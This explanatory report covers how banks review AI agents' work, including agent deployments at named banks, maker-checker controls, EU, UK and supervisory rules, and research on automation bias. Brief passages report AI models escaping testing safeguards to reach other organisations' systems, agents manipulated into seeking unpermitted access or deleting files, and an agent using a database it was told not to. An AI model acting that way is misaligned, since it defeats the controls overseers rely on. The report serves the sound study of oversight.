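# Human review of AI agents' work in banks: who reviews, what they check, how fatigue is managed and what they do when unsure

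## What AI agents do in banks and what a reviewer is for

An AI agent is software built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as databases and payment systems. A few banks used agents for routine office work in 2025, and more did in 2026. Agents now research alerts, which a bank's monitoring system raises when a transaction may be connected with crime. They also draft the documents used in lending decisions and fix payments with faulty addresses. Agents make mistakes, and banks rely largely on employees to catch them.

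An agent's output is whatever it hands over or proposes to do, which may be a decision, a document, a message or an action such as a payment. A reviewer is the person who must accept, change, reject or escalate that output. Escalating means passing the case to someone with more knowledge or authority.

### How an agent's output differs from a score or a chatbot's answer

Banks have used statistical models for decades. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and returns one number, and the bank can compare thousands of old scores with what the borrowers later did. A chatbot returns text, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can take the action itself. DBS, the Singapore bank, plans for its assistant to block or replace a customer's card within the conversation, a change it described in July 2026 as letting customers move "from asking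 to doing".

An agent also works through many steps, and an error at one of them can carry through to the end. Nimish Panchmatia, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, said in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* that failures become harder to trace as a chain of agents grows, so DBS caps the number of steps and puts checks between the stages. He also described an agent that has permission to query two databases, is told to use only one, and then finds that using both is faster. If it used both, its answer might still be correct, and the breach would show only in the record of its steps.

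Many of the steps are small decisions that nobody has written down as rules. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, said that an agent checking a new client's identity may have to decide whether to ask for another document, or whether a spouse who co-owns a company needs a separate check. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation accepts all of those decisions without checking them.

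An agent can explain its reasons in fluent prose, which helps a reviewer who compares them with the evidence. But a language model can justify a wrong conclusion just as fluently, and a busy reviewer may judge the writing instead of the evidence. Jonathan Pelosi of Anthropic, whose Claude model Goldman uses, told American Banker that Claude's outputs cite their sources and that no AI system can guarantee zero errors. A reviewer has to open those sources for the citations to be useful.

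### What agents do in banks in 2026

BNY, the New York bank that clears most US Treasury bills, has described its AI agents in unusual detail. It calls them "digital employees", and one digital employee can consist of several agents (Axios, *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, 2025). In February 2026 the bank had 134 of them, alongside about 48,100 people (InvestmentNews, *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents*, 2026). By May it had nearly 140, each with a login, an employee number and a human supervisor.

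That later count comes from *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study by Microsoft, which sells BNY cloud computing and AI tools. One digital employee in the study only checks addresses on cross-border payments. It uses a mapping service to work out which country's "York" the sender meant, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Another drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer has not settled, and a manager reviews each draft. Microsoft reports that payment validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, but doesn't say whether that time includes the person's review.

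In lending, a chain of 70 to 80 agents at DBS assembles credit memos, which the bank uses to approve loans to large companies. The agents pull together annual reports, news, internal notes and competitive analysis. Their draft is not ready for approval, and the relationship manager (the banker who looks after the client) questions it through a chat window and asks for supporting evidence. In August 2026 DBS began extending the system from a pilot of 150 employees to around 1,500, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. Scotiabank announced two agents in November. Kervin (2026), in *Scotiabank launches agentic AI tool to give bankers more client time*, reports that, by the bank's figures, financial analysis falls from an hour to under a minute and credit reviews are up to 30% faster. The gain for credit reviews is much smaller, presumably because people still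 do much of that work.

Banks' other main use of agents is investigating financial crime. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, estimates that agents halve the time spent researching fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, according to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026). In May, the banking-technology company FIS and Anthropic announced an agent that gathers evidence from across a bank's systems and compares it with known patterns of crime before an investigator reviews the case. CFOtech US reported that BMO and Amalgamated Bank are helping to develop it. In February, Goldman described plans to use agents, overseen by people, in trade accounting and client onboarding.

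There seems to be no industry-wide figure for how much of this work people still supervise step by step. At BNY and DBS, and in the FIS design, a person sees the output before anyone relies on it, but people mostly supervise the finished product. DBS comes closest to supervising the steps because it has checks between stages. Panchmatia said that innovation in what agents can do is moving five times as fast as innovation in controlling them, and wants that gap closed before the bank allows agents to act alone.

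Other statements suggest that agents will work with less supervision. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said in June that the bank would have agents in 2026 that run for an hour or two without a person, Quartz (2026) reported. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, foresees a move from AI as "copilot" to AI on "autopilot", according to Computer Weekly. By November, however, several US banks had restricted what their own agents can reach, after experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into other organisations' systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). One source in the report also described limits on how long agents may keep working.

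Some observers doubt that there is as much agent work as the announcements suggest. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption cautiously, because the industry has no clear definition and no way to measure the return. The counts above reflect the lack of a definition. BNY's figure of nearly 140 covers the whole bank and counts a bundle of agents as one, while DBS counts 70 or 80 in a single process, so the two numbers cannot be compared. The consultancy BCG (2025) found in November 2025 that most retail banks were still piloting AI, with limited results. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, described major US banks as past that stage by July 2026. Both could be right, since large Wall Street banks are not typical. Nearly every figure for time saved comes from a bank or its supplier.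 It seems safe to conclude that agents do real work at some large banks, mostly preparing things for people to approve, but it is hard to conclude much about other banks.

### The controls banks already had

Long before AI agents, banks used maker-checker, or four-eyes, control, in which one person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it. In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* (2025), former Bank of America executive Sumeet Chabria said it is typically used for high-value payments, settlement instructions and sanctions screening. A "six-eyes" check adds a third person.

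On paper an agent slots neatly into the maker's place. The old arrangement, though, assumed a maker who worked at human speed, so that the checker could more or less keep up. An agent may prepare more in an hour than a checker can read in a day. (One of Chabria's client banks was considering the reverse, with agents checking the work of people.)

The second inherited control is the three lines, which divide responsibility for risk across the whole bank. The business that runs a risk is the first line, the risk and compliance functions that challenge it are the second, and internal audit is the third. Morgan (2025), who works for the software vendor Pega, argues in *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop* that this structure matters even more with advanced AI. An agent's daily reviewer would normally be in the first line. The second line would ask whether the agent's error rate and the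 quality of review are acceptable, and audit would test whether the review happens as the bank has described it. The division can be less clear in anti-money-laundering work, because a compliance function that investigates the alerts itself is poorly placed to challenge that work independently.

With a human-in-the-loop, an output takes effect only after a person approves it, as with BNY's corrected payments. With a human-on-the-loop, the agent acts without approval while a person monitors it and can intervene. JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The response calls the human-in-the-loop an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. It adds that human review may have "practical limits" where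 agents work over many steps or with one another, and some bank supervisors also have doubts.

One limit of human review is that reviewers can trust the agent too much. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it is usually right, as when a reviewer approves the agent's proposal without opening the customer's file. Automation bias means following a system's advice even when other evidence in view contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might open the file, see unexplained cash deposits, and close the alert anyway because the agent recommended it. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have started to worry about complacency. Experiments also support this concern.

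### What a reviewer is for

Human review can mean several different jobs, and a bank that has not decided which one it wants done will have trouble choosing a reviewer.

A reviewer's most obvious job is to catch errors. This depends less on seniority than on having time, access to the records the agent used and some knowledge of how the agent tends to fail. Some of the checking does not need a person. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that a program can compare the settlement amount an agent extracted with the entry in the ledger.

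A reviewer can't determine from records alone whether a customer's account of a sudden cash income is believable, or whether to lend to a sound company in a shrinking industry. These decisions require judgement from someone with experience of such customers. The relationship managers at DBS who question a draft memo are using that judgement at least as much as they are looking for mistakes.

The two jobs are easy to confuse in practice. At BNY, reviewers sent back some of the payments agent's responses that were not wrong. Microsoft attributes this to habits from the way people used to do the work. That may be right, but an experienced reviewer sometimes has a reason for a habit. A rejection does not prove that the agent erred, and a bank that counts rejections as errors will misjudge both the agent and the reviewer.

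A bank may also need a reviewer because the law requires a person to make or sign a decision, however accurate the agent is. That person must have the right formal standing. Banks sometimes limit an agent's work with such duties in mind. For example, agents from Castellum.AI, a compliance-software company, investigate alerts and write the first drafts of suspicious activity reports, which US banks use to tell the authorities about possible crime, but the agents do not file them.

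Finally, someone must be accountable. JPMorgan Chase distinguishes accountability, which means that an identifiable person owns the system, its approved use and the material decisions made through it, from oversight, which covers the means of monitoring, challenging and intervening. The accountable person could be an executive who never reads an alert, but that executive must be able to restrict the agent or switch it off. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says a bank must establish who can intervene, the limits of delegation and the consequence of errors.

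For a money-laundering alert, the right people might be an analyst with time to read the file, a seasoned investigator for the doubtful cases, a compliance officer with authority to report, and the head of the unit that runs the agent. A small bank may have to combine some of these roles, but they should not all go to the analyst, who would then answer for errors without the time to find them or the power to stop the agent from making more. An executive who held them all would sign off on the work with very little checking.

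### An illustrative case

In this invented example, a bank uses an agent to handle 1,000 money-laundering alerts a day. For each alert, the agent proposes "close" or "investigate" and writes its reasons. The agent is wrong on 2% of alerts, or 20 a day. A wrong "close" may leave a crime unreported, while a wrong "investigate" wastes an investigator's time and may trouble an innocent customer.

A proper review, in which the reviewer opens the evidence and forms their own view, takes 12 minutes. A reviewer has six productive hours a day and so completes 30 reviews. The bank has ten reviewers.

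These assumptions seem plausible. Morgan reports 99% accuracy for an AI system that handles legal documents at Santander in Brazil. If the vendor's figure is a fair guide, a 2% error rate would be respectable. Argenti expects people working with agents to handle five to ten times as many cases, so 12 minutes per case would fit work that used to take one to two hours.

Ten reviewers at 30 reviews each can properly review 300 alerts a day. The other 700 get a hurried look or none. The bank would need 34 reviewers to review every alert properly. Each of them would see about 150 alerts in a five-day week, and the agent would be right on 147.

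## What the law and bank supervisors require of human review

The rules on human review vary widely in legal force. In the EU and the UK, legislation binds a bank that uses an AI agent to make decisions about individual people. Guidance from bank supervisors is not law, but a bank that ignores it can expect questions at its next inspection. Some of the most detailed texts are drafts or voluntary advice. None of these documents specifies how many of the example's 1,000 daily alerts a person must read.

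### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it lists as high-risk. For banks, the main entry on the list is software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties therefore apply to an agent that assesses applicants for a consumer loan, but not to one like DBS's, which drafts credit memos on large companies. The money-laundering agent in the example is probably not high-risk either, since closing an alert is not an assessment of creditworthiness.

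A system that only prepares material for someone else's assessment can sometimes fall outside the high-risk class, but not if it profiles people. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their finances. An agent that drafts a consumer's credit file would almost always profile the consumer.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops it. The provider must make it possible for the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

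- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

A bank would find it hard to defend a lending agent under Article 14 if the agent showed its reviewer a recommendation and an "approve" button while the evidence sat in another system that the reviewer couldn't open.

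Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs, normally for at least six months. A bank that builds its own lending agent is both provider and deployer, so both articles apply to it.

Neither article sets a minimum for the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The provider has to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but reviewers can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve every output. A human-on-the-loop who could reverse any decision and stop the agent might be enough.

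These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments, part of the digital omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. Banks therefore have about a year to prepare.

The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, cites a March 2026 opinion in which the European Central Bank called for shortening the list by excluding simple statistical methods such as logistic regression. That would exempt many traditional credit-scoring models, but not AI agents, which run on language models.

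### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is the standard example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

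In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it much riskier for banks to rely on an employee's signature to show that a decision was not "solely" automated. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, the agency explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

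The Court of Justice read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated and counted as profiling. The remaining question was whether the score itself significantly affected the applicant, since another company had refused the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

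The court also worried that protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would have rights against a lender that could not explain the score, but no equivalent rights against the agency that could. The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions, and the court left German judges to decide whether German law provided one.

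When an agent recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer nearly always agrees, their roles closely resemble those of SCHUFA and the lender. One difference is that SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas an applicant can put every question about a bank's own agent to the bank. The court also did not define "strongly". Even so, a bank that relied on the officer's signature alone would be taking a considerable legal risk.

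The EU's data protection authorities had already said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewing officer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The bank should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the system's risks to privacy.

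How often reviewers agree with the agent is weak evidence of whether they are really deciding. In the example, a perfect reviewer would accept 980 of the 1,000 proposals, and someone who approved everything without looking would accept all 1,000. To show that its reviewers are really deciding, a bank needs evidence of what they opened, how long they had and what they did when the agent was wrong.

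The AI Act and the GDPR also have different requirements, so a bank could comply with one while breaching the other. A person who watches a lending agent and can reverse any of its decisions may provide the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. But if the agent refuses an application that this person never looks at, the refusal is still solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

From 10 July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks use AI in decisions about customers under more specific conditions. Any decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks them, must involve "meaningful human intervention". Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

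In the example, this would not clearly require a person to approve every "close", because closing an alert normally changes nothing for the customer. If an "investigate" eventually led the bank to end its relationship with the customer, a person would have to take a real part in that decision.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

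The UK is more permissive than the EU about automated decisions. A UK bank may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells customers about them, lets customers respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when asked. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

A UK lender with too few reviewers can therefore lawfully treat its agent's decisions as automated and assign its experienced staff to appeals. That is probably safer than claiming that a person makes every decision when nobody has time to read the files. If that claim failed, the lender might also not have given customers the information and means of appeal required for automated decisions.

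### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisory guidance covers more of what agents do, including alerts and payments. The most detailed text on human oversight comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published a draft of 12 "sound practices" on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), and the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers after consulting on the draft. Practice 10 calls for human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.

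Voluntary practices can still matter to a bank. The law firm Skadden predicts in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that they will influence how supervisors work.

In the FSB's June draft, oversight is meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is a useful addition to the AI Act, which deals with competence and authority, because a reviewer who has both may still have nothing to gain from stopping a wrong output. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Judging reviewers by the number of alerts they clear would reward them for not looking closely.

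The draft also makes suggestions specific to agents. Banks could require approval by one or two people for payments above a certain value, and block agents from accessing payment systems directly. They could also record an agent's intermediate steps, including the databases it queries. This record would show whether an agent had used a database it was told not to use, the case that worried DBS's Panchmatia. The FSB also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. The staff who monitor an AI system after launch should not be the ones who designed it.

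The Reserve Bank of India pays more attention to the reviewer's state of mind. Its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, released for consultation on 24 June 2026, states that a bank's oversight of AI should take account of automation bias, over-reliance on outputs and decision fatigue. Overseers should have enough expertise to challenge an output, override it or escalate their concerns, and there should be a way to suspend the model or switch it off. Banks should also periodically review the oversight itself, including overrides and near misses.

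RBI defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that a bank uses to set loan prices, so an agent that influences decisions would almost certainly count too. The draft sets no limits on hours or caseloads, so each bank would have to work out what allowing for fatigue means. If the ten reviewers in the example had to sign off all 1,000 alerts, they would have 3.6 minutes for each instead of 12. A bank would struggle to convince an inspector that this schedule allowed for fatigue. The draft has no force until RBI issues a final version, and the wording could change.

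The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). They cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on governance and risk management apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from 7 October 2028.

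Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the life-cycle controls in the 2025 draft, so the detailed expectations on review presumably start on the later date. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. Singapore also has a cross-sector framework for agents and a proposed industry framework for financial agents, called SAFR.

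US supervisors give banks less guidance on human review. From 2011, they judged banks' models by a letter known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced it with revised guidance, which excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. Supervisors can still criticise a bank for unsafe practices, but the revised guidance sets no specific standard for reviewing an agent's work.

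UK supervisors also rely mostly on their general guidance about models, SS1/23. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and several participants called that guidance pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, but some asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice.

### Approving outputs or answering for the process

Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB regard human checks of individual outputs as an inadequate way to control generative AI, the trade publication Risk.net reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They think it more important that a bank makes someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have done before AI. For money-laundering alerts, that person would answer for everything from the first flag to the closed case, including the crimes the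 bank misses. The UK already makes senior bank managers personally accountable for the areas they run.

A test at a large life insurer, described by DIGIT, supports this view. People manipulated AI agents into trying to get into systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Reading the agents' finished work might not have revealed either attempt. In its June draft, quoted in The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB also warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly.

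In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on mistaken assumptions about human oversight. A central one is that having a person in the process is enough to make oversight work. The paper does not bind banks, but a bank could use it to test its own plans.

The industry has made similar arguments. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. In its reply to the FSB, GFMA asked for wording that could not be read as requiring human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work as well as manual steps that add nothing, and be easier to sustain. GFMA wanted supervisors to judge oversight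 by whether it works rather than whether a review step formally exists.

GFMA also pointed out that approving agents before launch is not enough, because their abilities can change afterwards, and called for continuous monitoring while they run. It disliked the FSB's suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees", an approach close to BNY's.

Banks have an interest in this argument because reviewers cost money. The officials have no such interest, which makes the shared criticism more persuasive. But GFMA does not explain how a bank would prove that its oversight works, and without an agreed measure, almost any bank could claim that it does. Responsibility for the process is also not enough for individual customers. An agent with a 2% error rate may be part of a well-run process, but a customer whose account the bank has wrongly closed still needs someone who can look at the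 case and change the result.

The two positions are compatible for much of what agents do. The officials object to treating approval of each output as the main control, which most of the rules do not require. The rules require people who understand the system and can override it, and a person must take a real part in certain decisions about individuals. A bank can make one executive answerable for the alert process, monitor all 1,000 alerts automatically and keep its reviewers for cases where their judgement could change the result. The FSB's June draft accommodates both positions by allowing machines to do most of the monitoring while keeping the bank and its people accountable.

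They do conflict over loans to individuals in the EU. Under the GDPR, no amount of monitoring turns an automatic refusal into a human decision. The lender must either have someone properly consider the application or rely on one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards that go with it. Having a person click "approve" on everything would satisfy neither the officials nor the court.

The table sets out what each regime demands as of December 2026. The FSB's row draws on the detail in its June draft.

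| Regime and status | Competence | Authority | Override | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring of individuals: binding, duties start 2 December 2027 | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority, with support from the bank | Able to reverse any output and stop the system | Automatic logs, normally for at least six months |
| GDPR Article 22: binding now | Competent to change the decision, under regulators' guidelines | Authority to change the decision, under the same guidelines | Human intervention on request where the contract or consent exception applies | Bank must be able to show that human involvement was real |
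| EU anti-money-laundering regulation: applies from 10 July 2027 | Not spelled out | Meaningful intervention in decisions about customers | Customer can challenge the decision | Bank must be able to explain the decision |
| UK data protection law: new test in force since February 2026 | Not spelled out, but involvement must be meaningful | Not spelled out, but involvement must be meaningful | Human intervention on request for automated decisions | Bank must be able to show that it complied |
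| FSB sound practices: final, voluntary | Able to assess outputs and understand the system's limits | Sufficient authority and incentive to intervene | Ways to halt or constrain the system | Overrides, agents' steps and transactions |
| RBI guidance: draft of June 2026 | Adequate expertise and understanding of the model | Able to challenge and escalate | Override, suspension and kill switch | Periodic review of decisions, overrides and near misses |
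| MAS guidelines: final, applying in stages from October 2027 | In proportion to risk | Clear accountability for the board and senior management | In proportion to risk | In proportion to risk |
| US model risk guidance: revised April 2026, agents out of scope | Nothing specific to agents | Nothing specific to agents | Nothing specific to agents | Nothing specific to agents |

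## Why people miss the errors of a system that is usually right

Article 14 of the AI Act and similar rules assume that a trained reviewer with the evidence and the authority to object will notice when an agent is wrong. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the early 1990s, mostly with flight simulators and images such as airport X-rays. They have found that people often stop watching a system that keeps working, follow its advice despite contrary evidence, and overlook things that seldom appear.

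The classic experiments on these failures are 20 to 30 years old, and none involved a language model. They show how reviewers go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often a bank's reviewers will. Experiments from 2026 come closer, but they also took place outside banking.

### Complacency about a steady system

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment on complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high for some people, constantly low for others, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

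After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the routine was. People seem to become complacent only when something else competes for their attention.

That may be little reassurance to a bank whose reviewers only check alerts, because reading a customer's file takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge, and the reviewer's attention is also divided among the other 29 files in the day's queue. An agent that is wrong on 2% of alerts every week also has the kind of steady error rate that encouraged complacency in the simulator.

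Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't cure it. They also saw the two as overlapping problems that both depend on where people direct their attention.

### Following advice against the evidence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

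A reviewer could make either kind of error with the anti-money-laundering agent in the example. The agent might propose "close" without mentioning a run of transfers to a newly formed company, and a reviewer who never looked for such transfers would make an error of omission. Or the agent might confuse the customer with a sanctioned person of the same name and propose "investigate". A reviewer who accepted that proposal even though the screen showed that the two people had different dates of birth would make an error of commission.

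Skitka measured both kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red, required a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

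Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The wrong instructions led to even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, with nearly a quarter following all six and only one student following none.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. They also reported as much effort as the students who worked without it. Reminding reviewers that an agent makes mistakes may therefore do little good, and reviewers who feel they are working hard may still be checking poorly.

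The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because its correct prompts outweighed its failures. A bank that uses an agent could similarly end up with fewer errors in total, including some that an unaided analyst would have caught.

### Errors that seldom appear

People miss rare things even when no machine is advising them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed targets four times as often. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss targets more often when they are rare.

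Researchers still disagree about the cause. An early explanation was that searchers become more willing to answer "nothing there". Eye-tracking studies later showed that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it. Similarly, a bank reviewer might never open the page with the suspicious transfers, or might open it and accept an innocent explanation too easily.

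Boredom may be a large part of why people miss these errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. The researchers regularly asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the extra misses in the 10% group.

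How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent's overall error rate can therefore make the reviewer's task look easier than it is. If the agent in the example made ten equally common kinds of error, each would affect 0.2% of alerts. A reviewer who read 30 alerts a day would see each kind about once every 17 working days.

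Remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only one raised detection, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts: short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. Those bursts also led to more false alarms. (Putting deliberate errors into a review queue relies on a similar idea.)

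Finding a shape in a picture takes seconds, but properly reviewing an alert takes 12 minutes and a good deal of reasoning. A bank's reviewers may therefore not show the same fourfold increase, though they would have at least as much opportunity to get bored.

### Checking the work of language models and agents

There seems to be no published experiment in which bank staff, auditors or compliance officers check an agent's work while researchers know which outputs are wrong. The closest study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), is from programming. It gave 36 people six tasks each and an agent that wrote the code.

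In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic test, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, it passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. To find these hidden defects, participants had to read the code, think through the requirements or try their own examples. They knew the test covered only basic functions.

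Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Several things went along with better detection:

- **Skill.** Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.
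- **Time.** Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone on the repair.
- **A recent failure.** When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of 11. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that a fright does not keep people alert for long.
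- **Feedback.** Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out. Practice could explain some of the gain.

The task mattered at least as much. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the task closest to bank work, reconciling a customer's charges, but only 8% in another. A bank that measured how often reviewers caught errors in one kind of alert could badly misjudge how often they would catch them in another.

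The 39% figure could be too high or too low for a bank. Two-thirds of the agent's outputs in the experiment contained a fault, compared with one in 50 in the example, so the programmers had much more reason to be suspicious. But most of them were not experts, and an experienced investigator might do better.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to that hope. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias gave experts work that suited their expertise. Where studies did find bias under such conditions, it was much weaker.

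Wrong advice can mislead experts too, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate must have been higher than 7% among cases where it was wrong.

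A common plan is to send people the cases where confidence in the AI's answer is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 such questions, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of help, showing people the AI's leading answers, made them much more accurate on the 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the 76. People who saw wrong answers from the AI adopted them more often than not. A bank that sends reviewers its doubtful alerts along with the agent's proposal could have the same problem. One possible remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the proposal.

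People also use poor shortcuts to judge an AI's work. Studies collected in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) found that users take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and that an agent will do what its plan describes.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year even though courts penalise people for them. Some of the filings came from people without a lawyer. The count can't show how often checking catches errors, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. But looking up a citation is easier than judging most alerts, and even the threat of a penalty did not ensure that people did it.

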